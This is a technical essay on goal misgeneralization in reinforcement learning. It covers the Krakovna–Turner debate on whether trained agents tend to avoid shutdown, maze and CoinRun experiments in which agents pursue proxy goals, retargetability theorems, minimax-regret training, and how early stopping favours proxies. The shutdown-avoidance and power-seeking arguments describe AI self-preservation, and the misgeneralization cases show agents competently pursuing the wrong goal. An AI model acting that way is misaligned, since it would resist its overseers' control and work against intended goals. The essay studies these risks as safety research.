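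Alex Turner, whose theorem Krakovna and Kramar had used, objected in an online exchange with Krakovna that their result is not probable. Turner thinks trained networks are already known not to learn a random training-compatible goal, and that there was never a good reason to expect them to. Turner sees reward as a signal that shapes a network's computations, and thinks that calling reward functions "goals" obscures this.

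Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks to steer a mouse through random mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the first network's cheese was always in the top-right square. For the others, it was placed at random within a top-right block, which ranged from 2×2 to 15×15 squares depending on the network. The first network learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Networks trained with larger blocks did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but the researchers were somewhat surprised to find that the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the block was quite large.

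*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the 5×5 network on 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the top-right block and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some junction. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In many of the others it went to the corner, and in some it stopped at neither.

When the cheese is always in the corner square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" both earn the full reward, so either could be the learned goal. When the cheese can be in any of 25 squares, a mouse that walks to the corner and waits there often gets nothing. If training selected for reward first and used everything else only to break ties, the 5×5 network should always go to the cheese. It doesn't, so Turner argues that it has learned several partial goals rather than a training-compatible goal,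 that these become active in different situations, and that at least one of them doesn't maximize the training reward.

### How well the mouse did in training

This argument would be strongest if the network had often missed the cheese in training, but it hardly ever did. The 2022 paper gives no reward curve for the 5×5 network, but when Ulisse Mini repeated the training with a fresh network, the reward per episode rose quickly and levelled off at the maximum of 10. The original network also performed essentially perfectly on new mazes when the cheese was in the top-right block. Its notable failures all came when the cheese was somewhere it had never been in training.

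So the maze is not a case of a network that fell visibly short of its training optimum. "Go to the cheese if it is in the top-right block, and otherwise to the corner" earns the full reward in training, and a reward function that expresses this rule is training-compatible. Turner is right that "go to the corner" alone is not. But that only shows that it can't be the network's entire goal. (The reward curve does leave room for small inefficiencies, because it records whether the mouse arrived and not how fast. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a ten-step detour costs only 1% of the return.)

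Turner's better argument is about the uniform draw. Suppose a maze has 200 open squares. If the mouse's goal is a random list of rewards for unvisited states, the square with the highest reward is equally likely to be any of the 200, so a patient mouse would settle in the corner in about one maze in 200. Squares in different mazes are also different states, so a mouse that went to the corner in one new maze would be no more likely to do so in the next. The real mouse goes to the cheese or the corner in most mazes. Turner's own hypothesis is that a network picks up motivations related to whatever regularly accompanied its rewards. Before seeing how the network behaved in new mazes, Turner predicted from this hypothesis that the mouse would head for the top-right block and seek the cheese more strongly once there.

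Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network will generalize, at least when the new states do not overlap with the training states. She claimed that one can predict shutdown avoidance even if one can predict nothing else. Turner accepted this and acknowledged having mixed up "probable" and "predictive". In Turner's revised view, shutdown avoidance is predictive if the assumptions hold, but the maze shows that they are improbable.

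The maze evidence seems to be strong evidence against a uniform draw, but weak evidence about whether real networks would avoid shutdown. Krakovna suggested that the motivations in Turner's hypothesis would also lead to some power-seeking, since power helps with most of the things that accompany reward. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the swaps produce a fraction only if swapped goals are equally likely. Krakovna also complained that Turner's hypothesis was too informal to test properly. Turner replied that the predictions were clear enough to grade even if the theory behind them was not.

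### Whether some reward function fits anyway

Another participant in the exchange asked why the maze results should count against reward functions. Although several factors influence the mouse's choices, it could still be acting optimally for some reward function that matches the training reward on the training mazes.

Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese: the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, and the straight-line distances from the cheese to the junction and to the top-right corner. The predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always guessing "yes", and the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of the three distances was longer. A mouse that attached one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner would care only about the number of steps, because that determines how long it takes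 to reach each of them.

The evidence is stronger for the distance from the cheese to the corner than for the straight-line distance from the junction. Dropping the distance to the corner lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, and its effect had the same sign in all thirteen networks on which Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect was zero or reversed in four of those networks. The straight-line distance is also closely correlated (0.89) with the number of steps from the junction.

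A reward function can account for such effects if it can vary from maze to maze. Suppose a junction is four steps from the cheese and six from the corner, the cheese and the corner are each worth 1, and γ = 0.9. From the junction, the cheese is worth 0.656 and the corner 0.531, so the mouse should go to the cheese. In a second maze with the same step distances, the cheese is farther from the corner in a straight line, and the mouse goes to the corner. No fixed pair of values can explain both choices. But if the cheese is worth only 0.7 in the second maze, its value from the junction falls to 0.459, which is less than the corner's. Krakovna and Kramar's definition allows this because a state includes the layout of the maze.

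The reply is therefore correct, but fitting a reward function this way is easy. Someone who adjusts the value of the cheese after seeing each choice can't predict the next one. To be predictive in Shah's sense, the reward function would need a short rule for how the value of the cheese depends on the maze, and that rule would closely resemble the context-dependent goals that Mini and colleagues describe.

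Krakovna and Kramar describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. In the exchange, Turner doubted that the network computes a reward function internally and maximizes it. The theorem doesn't require this, because it uses only the agent's choices and the rewards that would make them optimal. Krakovna said that implicit representations of desired features would be enough, and there is good evidence that the maze network has something like them. Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer track the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

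Krakovna had also offered to use the term "utility functions" instead of "reward functions", and she considered utility functions equivalent to value functions in this setting. Turner answered that a trained network's policy and its value function can reflect different goals. Langosco and colleagues had found this in CoinRun, where the policy learned to move right although the critic that guided its training assigned high value to the wall.

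This is a good reason not to infer a network's goal from its critic, and it casts doubt on the idea that all parts of a network share a single goal. It doesn't show that the policy has no goal. As another participant replied, the policy may act consistently with some value function even if the critic computes a different one. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about the agent's actions, so the policy is the relevant part.

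### Choosers that are not optimal

Turner had come to regret the earlier work behind this theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Turner and four co-authors, proved that most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent alive and its options open. Turner later wrote that the paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained policy optimizes, added disclaimers to it, and told Krakovna of sometimes fantasizing about retracting it. Turner still stands by the mathematics and considers the paper well written within its scope. Turner judges that the sequel, written with Tadepalli, makes the mistake to a lesser degree and is more likely to apply to realistic agents, because it does not assume optimality.

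Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure by p(X | θ), the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameters are θ. The parameters could be a utility function, a reward function or just a number. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, for example shutdown and the four rooms. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation of the parameters such that, whenever θ makes A more likely than B, the permuted θ makes B more likely than A. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same parameters twice, then among the permuted versions of any θ, at least n times as many make B more likely as make A more likely. Krakovna and Kramar's reward swaps are permutations of this kind.

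Many procedures that are far from optimal satisfy the definition. Suppose the agent can bring about shutdown or any of four rooms, and the five outcomes have utilities of 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with utility above 2.5. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 0.1 is very noisy. The table gives the probability of shutdown for each utility that shutdown could have.

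| Procedure | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Satisficer | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 37% | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14% | 20% |
| Minimizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The average is the same for every procedure that chooses based only on utilities. Across all possible orders, such a procedure picks each of the five outcomes equally often, so it picks shutdown a fifth of the time. The maximizer is one such procedure, but the average doesn't depend on how good the agent is at picking the best outcome. The tendency to avoid shutdown comes entirely from there being four ways to stay on and one way to shut down.

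The theorem doesn't apply to agents that aren't retargetable, such as an agent that always shuts down whatever its parameters, or one that imitates demonstrations and has no utility function to permute.

The theorem also requires that the agent can carry out its choice competently, even if it isn't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. The noisy chooser in the table errs only in choosing where to go, and then gets there. By contrast, an agent with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake on each move would reach a room twenty moves away only 12% of the time, whichever room it picked. A policy that takes random actions in Pac-Man usually dies early, while one that picks a random final state and navigates to it competently has to stay alive for most of the game.

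### Whether a training process can be retargeted

For a trained network, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. This procedure takes the training reward as its parameter and outputs a policy, which brings about some outcome. The training process is retargetable if permuting the reward would produce a policy with a different outcome.

The fraction then means something different from the one in Krakovna and Kramar's result. They hold the training reward fixed and count the goals an agent could have learned from it, whereas Turner and Tadepalli count the training rewards a developer could have chosen. Turner and Tadepalli's approach has the advantage of not needing to assume that the policy aims at reward, or has any goal, as long as changing the reward changes what the policy does. The disadvantage is that developers don't choose rewards by shuffling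 them, an objection Thorstad makes to power-seeking theorems in general. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows that design requires some judgement, but not what will happen when designers use theirs.

Whether real training processes are retargetable depends largely on how well they explore. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects items and avoids traps over many rooms. They consider rewards that assign a weight to each kind of item the player holds at the end. DQN, a 2015 algorithm, explores too poorly to train policies that leave the first room. The network never receives rewards from other rooms, so no permutation of the reward weights could make it leave, and the process is not retargetable in this respect.

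An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is more retargetable. Suppose it trains a policy that stays in the first room, where there is a key. The key must have a higher weight than the sword that lies farther on, because otherwise the policy would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two weights would make the policy leave the room to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect that Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for games with rare rewards, is more retargetable still. They speculate that this is a general pattern, because people value a training method partly for its ability to train agents for many tasks.

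Poor exploration can reverse the result. In the example with four rooms, suppose that every training run discovers the shutdown option but has only a 10% chance of discovering each room, independently of the others. Then about 66% of runs (0.9⁴) discover no room and produce a policy that shuts down. The trained agent is therefore more likely to shut down than stay on under all 120 arrangements of the rewards, whereas an optimally trained agent would stay on under at least four fifths of them.

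Nobody seems to have measured retargetability in this sense for a large network, which would require repeating the training under many permuted rewards. Mini and colleagues measured a related property by changing the maze network after training. When they set one of the 32,768 activations in the middle layer to a high value, the mouse often went towards the square corresponding to that activation's position. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path to the square. Over all squares of 13×13 mazes with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. At 0.7 per move, the mouse has a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong turn, though it can still arrive by a less direct route. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. So the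 network can be redirected, but more easily towards places the mouse already tended to go, and the theorem's permutations would have to overcome this kind of asymmetry.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider training that stops after a limited time. They conjecture that if a training process would become retargetable in the limit of infinitely many steps, then under mild conditions it shows the same tendencies from some finite step onwards. They give value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal policies, as an example. They don't estimate how many steps are enough.

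## Near-optimal policies and rare training situations

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mouse's training levels and partway down the long corridor in the other 1%. A mouse that always takes the short corridor has a regret of 0.81 in the rare levels and none in the others, so its average regret is 0.0081. This mouse is not exactly optimal, because it could get more reward by going for the cheese in the rare levels, but it is near-optimal with a tolerance of ε = 0.01.

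The same tolerance rules out some mice that have the intended goal. A mouse that goes for the cheese in both levels, but takes the long way round one time in ten when the cheese is in the corner, has an average regret of 0.0137. Its return in training is lower than that of the mouse that ignores the cheese.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define distinguishing situations precisely by classifying levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. For the proxy "reach the corner", the level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and the level with the cheese in the long corridor is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.81.

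A C-distinguishing level needs only one such policy. For example, if walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so policies that go straight to the cheese and policies that avoid it are equally good for a mouse that wants the corner. That level is distinguishing, although such a mouse might still eat the cheese. If walls cut off the cheese instead, the level is non-distinguishing, because every policy gets a return of zero and the mouse can't learn anything from it.

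A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change in how common C-distinguishing levels are. In training, these levels have a total probability of α, and all the others are non-distinguishing. In deployment, they have a higher probability, β. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was exactly 0.

### What a tolerance on average return permits

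The usual objective in reinforcement learning is expected return on the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that this objective permits goal misgeneralization whenever α ≤ ε. In that case, at least one policy within ε of the best expected return in training is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return there for the intended goal.

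The proof constructs the policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In every C-distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. These levels have probability α in training and the loss in each is at most 1, so the average training loss is at most α and therefore within ε. In deployment they have probability β, so the average loss is more than βC.

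For example, let α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. The policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance. If β = 0.95 and C = 0.9, it loses more than 0.855 in deployment, where the maximum loss is 1.

The result also holds when α and ε are both 0, as in an ideal version of the original CoinRun experiment. In that case, further optimization on the same levels could not rule out the proxy. When α is positive, exact optimality rules it out, so the failure is possible only because training is imperfect.

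If α ≤ ε, a policy can follow the proxy in every distinguishing level. With a smaller tolerance ε, it can still follow the proxy in some of them. If distinguishing levels make up a larger share of deployment than of training, but the mix of them is the same, each unit of average loss allowed in training permits up to β/α units in deployment. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.95, this factor is 95, so a tolerance of 0.001 permits a deployment loss of 0.095, and a tolerance of 0.005 permits 0.475. If deployment includes kinds of distinguishing levels that were absent from training, even a tolerance of zero does not limit the loss in those levels.

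### What a tolerance on worst-case regret permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with minimax expected regret, a rule for decisions under uncertainty that they trace to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. Under this rule, the best policy is the one whose highest expected regret across distributions of levels is lowest.

They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best return in deployment, whatever α and β are. In their setting the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level, and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. With ε = 0.02, it loses at most 0.02 in the deployment where the other policy could lose more than 0.855. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on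 every possible distribution satisfies the minimax criterion with that ε.

The proof doesn't involve a proxy. The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of the objective, so the hard part is finding a policy that meets the objective. In practice, a second program, called the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the adversary always gets within η of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η.

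It weakens more when the policy can't see the whole level. Suppose the mouse has to choose a corridor before it knows where the cheese is. To minimize its worst-case regret, it should take the short corridor about 15% of the time, which gives a regret of about 0.118 in both levels. If the cheese is always in the long corridor in deployment, the mouse's regret stays at about 0.118, although it would be zero if the mouse always took the long corridor. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stagnate for this reason. Once the policy has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary selects only levels where regret can't fall, even if the policy could still improve in others. The paper proposes a stricter version of the objective, under which learning continues.

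### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three 13×13 mazes, modelled on environments in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is to go to the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is to go to a dish, where the cheese usually lies. Reaching the dish ends the episode but gives no reward by itself. In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Keys are usually scarce, so it makes sense to collect them all, but doing so wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

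The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the trained networks on distinguishing levels. The baseline method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. The last column of the table gives the share at which domain randomization stopped misgeneralizing.

| Environment | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
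|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

At lower shares, the networks still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the proxy, so they were competent but had the wrong goal.

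The other methods build on *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), in which Michael Dennis and co-authors introduced training with a regret-maximizing adversary. One of them, PLR, samples levels from the same distribution as the baseline, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the policy only on those. Another, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variants of a distinguishing level but not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

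Both methods need the best possible return in a level to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways to get it. One uses the highest return the policy has achieved in that level. The other calculates the exact value with a search algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

The regret-based methods usually trained on far more distinguishing levels than the baseline, and they generalized correctly at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000. At a share of zero, it had no distinguishing levels to copy, but ACCEL still succeeded when the researchers allowed edits that could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

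An adversary that maximizes regret also works better than one that just makes levels hard. When the adversary instead selected levels with low return, up to about 80% of the levels it collected in Cheese in the Corner were mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Networks trained this way learned little and did badly even in the usual levels. A maze with unreachable cheese has the lowest possible return but no regret, so a regret-maximizing adversary doesn't keep it.

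### Where the adversary failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the highest return from past episodes as its estimate of the best possible return. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, but it is much less likely to find three by chance when the maze has only three. The estimated best return was therefore too low in the distinguishing levels, and so was the adversary's estimate of regret.

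In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of such estimates. A level gets a high score only if the policy has done well in it at least once, which is unlikely in the hardest levels. Their alternative gives a level a high score if the critic's prediction at some point in an episode is well above what the policy ends up with. They report that this method finds harder levels and trains better policies.

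Mead and colleagues' method might not transfer directly to goal misgeneralization. A critic can overestimate the return in an unsolvable level, so the method gives a score of zero to any level that the policy has never solved. But a mouse that always heads for the corner may never solve a level with the cheese elsewhere, and the rule would then discard the levels the mouse most needs to train on. Estimates based on the best past return have the same problem, since they also give zero regret if every attempt has failed.

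### Training for longer

A simpler way to show the network more distinguishing levels is to train it for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the network gradually stopped misgeneralizing. This fits the theorem about expected return, because longer training should lower ε. At smaller shares, the network improved only slightly, and domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million.

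The runs at the smallest shares may still have been too short. If episodes are about equally long in both kinds of level, a network with a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels spends about 200,000 of its first 200 million steps in them, and it was only beginning to improve by then. With a 0.01% share, even 1.5 billion steps include only about 150,000 in distinguishing levels. So the experiment shows that longer training is an inefficient remedy, but not that it would never work.

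### Two percent in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues had earlier varied the share of CoinRun training levels that had the coin in a random place. When the share was 2%, or about 2,000 levels, the network ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues claim only that goal generalization is "greatly improved". The experiment included no share between 0 and 2%, so a smaller share could be enough.

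The 2% is closer to the 1% in Cheese on a Dish than to the 10% in the other two mazes. One plausible reason is that a CoinRun network has to cross the whole level, so even one that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. Each accidental reward gives the training algorithm something to reinforce. In a maze, the route to the corner seldom passes through a randomly chosen square.

These thresholds roughly indicate how large ε is in practice. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner gives up at most 1% of the attainable return, and domain randomization did not correct this in 200 million steps. In CoinRun, when the share is 2%, a network that always ignores the coin gives up at most 2%, and training mostly corrected this. So there seems to be no single tolerance that a developer could look up before training and compare with α.

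### Possible and likely failures

The theorem about expected return shows only that some near-optimal policy misgeneralizes. Policies that always go for the cheese are also near-optimal, and which kind training selects depends on the network and the algorithm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they model what is possible and leave out which policies training tends to select.

One of their experiments shows how much these tendencies matter. The network in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, making the dish easier to learn about. When a single grid marked the dish, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares. The extra grids add no information and leave α and the reward unchanged, so the theorem applies equally to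 both versions.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 networks to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them in a second stage to find another object. They then had each network choose between two objects, in 276 pairings. The networks tended to choose by shape more than by colour, and a preference from the first stage often persisted through the second. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite bias in one maze, where a network trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. One could not have predicted either result from near-optimality in training.

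### Equal tolerances, unequal effort

Comparing the two objectives at the same ε, as in the example with 0.02, makes the minimax criterion look easier to meet than it is. A network that fails completely in one level out of 200 and is perfect in the rest has an average regret of at most 0.005, but its worst-case regret may be close to 1. To meet the minimax criterion with ε = 0.02, it could not have a regret above 0.02 in any level.

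It is fairer to compare what each objective would need to achieve the same result in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 0.95 and the same mix of distinguishing levels, training on average return would have to reach an average regret of about 0.0002, a hundredth of the original tolerance, to guarantee a loss of at most 0.02. The mathematics doesn't show whether this is harder to achieve than a regret of 0.02 in every level.

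The experiments compare the methods after the same number of training steps, which is closer to equal effort. The regret-based methods still took about twice as long to run in the two cheese environments, because the adversary has to try out levels that the policy doesn't train on.

The trained networks probably did not satisfy the minimax criterion with a small ε either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze, placed the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn, and tested one network from each training configuration. Networks trained with more advanced methods got the cheese in more of the squares, but some networks failed when it was in certain squares. The results therefore support shifting training towards high-regret levels, but they are not a direct test of the guarantee.

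### Rewards and access in rare situations

The adversary must be able to produce distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in them, but the designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing. Both requirements are easy to meet in the mazes, since a program can put the cheese anywhere and check whether the mouse has reached it. The guarantee covers only situations within the designer's set of levels, so it may not extend to a system's first real chance to avoid shutdown. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to 2024 work by Trinh and co-authors, in which an agent asks an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

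Minimax regret can become a disadvantage if the reward is wrong in rare situations. Suppose the scoring program rewards the wrong outcome in one level out of a thousand. A policy that always behaves as its designers intend loses at most 0.001 on average, so a tolerance of 0.02 on average return permits it. But its measured regret in the faulty level may be close to 1, so a tolerance of 0.02 on worst-case regret excludes it. An adversary that searches for high regret would also tend to find the faulty level and train the policy on it repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations, and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in them.

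### A conclusion that weakens gradually

Some theorems about capable agents tolerate error much better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as reaching several states in order. They assume that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then work out, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of the observer's estimate is at most

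√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer estimates P by asking the agent to choose between two goals. One requires the action to lead to the state in question at most k times in a fixed number of tries, and the other requires it to do so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one goal to the other gives the estimate. If P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.071 for a perfect agent, 0.075 for one with δ = 0.1, and 0.1 for one with δ = 0.5. By contrast, with α = 0.01, raising the tolerance on average return from 0 to 0.01 permits complete misgeneralization.

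*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random, but only if δ is below one half. An agent that flipped a coin to pick between the two goals, and then pursued its choice perfectly, would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would contain no information about P.

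The bound of Richens and colleagues allows for imperfect agents because it assumes that the failure rate δ holds for every goal separately, much like a limit on worst-case regret. If an agent does very well on average but fails completely at a few goals, δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The observer's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

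## Early stopping and underfitting

A tolerance on average return permits a policy that follows the proxy, but training might never produce one. The outcome depends on what the network learns first. In linear regression, we can calculate the order of learning exactly, and a model with just two weights can follow the proxy for a long time before it converges to the intended goal.

### Two features

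Suppose a model has to predict g, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and could represent cheese on the right or on the left. Its inputs are a goal feature, g itself, and a proxy feature, 2p, which is twice as large. Here p is also ±1 and equals g in 99% of cases. The model's output is f = w₁g + 2w₂p, and its prediction is the sign of f. Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces a loss equal to half the average of (g − f)².

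Only the weights w* = (1, 0) give zero loss, because any weight on the proxy causes errors when the two features disagree. The data therefore determine the goal at the optimum, and an observer who assumed training had reached the optimum would conclude that the model follows g.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes the weights at the rate

dw/dt = Σ(w* − w),

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the features. Its rows are (1, 1.96) and (1.96, 4), and the 1.96 is 2 × (0.99 − 0.01). An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix only stretches, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Along each of these directions the gap between w and w* shrinks at a rate of λ times its current size. After time t, a fraction exp(−λt) of the gap remains, so the model has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt).

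The two eigenvalues are 4.97 and 0.032. The large one belongs to the direction (0.44, 0.90), which raises both weights together. The small one belongs to (0.90, −0.44), which raises the goal's weight and lowers the proxy's. In that direction the two features nearly cancel whenever they agree, so almost all of the training signal comes from the 1% of cases where they disagree. The weights over time are

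w₁(t) = 1 − 0.196 exp(−4.97t) − 0.804 exp(−0.032t)

w₂(t) = 0.397 [exp(−0.032t) − exp(−4.97t)].

The table shows the output for g = +1, where the correct value is 1.

| Time t | Loss remaining | Output when the features agree | Output when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| 15 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.68 |

By t = 1, training has removed 97.6% of the loss, but the model still follows the proxy whenever the features disagree, and it does so until t = 14.7. If the features disagree in only 0.1% of cases, the small eigenvalue falls to 0.0032 and the model stops following the proxy at t = 147. For small disagreement rates α, this happens at about t = 0.147/α.

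The proxy's larger scale is essential, because with equal scales the output in the disagreeing cases would have the goal's sign from the start. With the larger proxy, this output initially changes at a rate of 1 − 4 × 0.98 = −2.92, where 4 is the square of the proxy's scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a simplified neural network. Early in training, the network learns the unreliable feature faster if that feature's strength, reduced by a factor that depends on how often it misleads, is still greater than the reliable feature's strength.

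In a linear model, six copies of a feature act like one feature at √6 ≈ 2.4 times the scale. This may be part of why the dish's six identical grids encouraged misgeneralization in Cheese on a Dish.

### A penalty instead of a stopwatch

Underfitting can produce the same behaviour in a model that has finished training. Ridge regression adds a penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²) to the average squared error, which keeps the weights small. In the two-feature example, the weights that minimize the penalized loss are proportional to 0.1584 + μ for the goal and 1.96μ for the proxy. When g = +1 and the features disagree, the output is therefore proportional to

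0.1584 − 2.92μ,

which is negative for any μ above 0.054. At μ = 0.1, for instance, the output in these cases settles at −0.20. More training would correct a model stopped at t = 5, but it would do nothing for this one, which already minimizes its training objective. The developer would have to lower the penalty, or show the model more cases where the features disagree.

Stopping early and penalizing large weights are nonetheless closely related. Ridge regression with penalty μ fits a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the eigendirection with eigenvalue λ, and gradient flow stopped at time t fits a fraction 1 − exp(−λt). Both are near 1 for large eigenvalues and near 0 for small ones. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two by setting μ = 1/t and prove that, at any stopping time, the expected squared error of the stopped model's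 weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge model. The match is approximate, and in the example the switch at t = 14.7 corresponds to a penalty of 0.068, while the actual threshold is 0.054.

Ali and colleagues also give an exact version, in which the stopped model minimizes squared error plus a penalty of λ/(exp(λt) − 1) on each eigendirection. At t = 1, this penalty is 0.035 for the direction that raises both weights and 0.98 for the one that shifts weight from the proxy to the goal. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the equivalence to gradient descent with any schedule of step sizes. So in linear regression, a stopped model is optimal for an implicit objective rather than the one it was trained on, and this implicit objective most heavily penalizes the change that would separate the goal from the proxy.

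### What networks learn first

Real networks are not linear, and reinforcement learning doesn't minimize a squared error to a known target and can converge much more slowly. But researchers have found a similar order of learning, which they call simplicity bias, in many networks. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, reviews the evidence. Image classifiers first learn the average difference between classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models first learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same progression in networks that generate images by removing noise.

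*Position* also warns that the bias may really be towards patterns that are unusually common in the training data, which in nature often happen to be simple. This matters for goal misgeneralization because a network could then learn a complicated proxy that is almost always present before it learns a simple goal that shows up rarely.

In 2020, Harshay Shah and co-authors tested simplicity bias in an extreme form. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Using larger networks or several kinds of regularization didn't remove this reliance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task, separates out the strongest components of what the networks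 have learned, and finds that they generally learn features of the photograph too. A network can therefore contain a feature that doesn't affect its behaviour, so behaviour alone may understate what further training has to build on.

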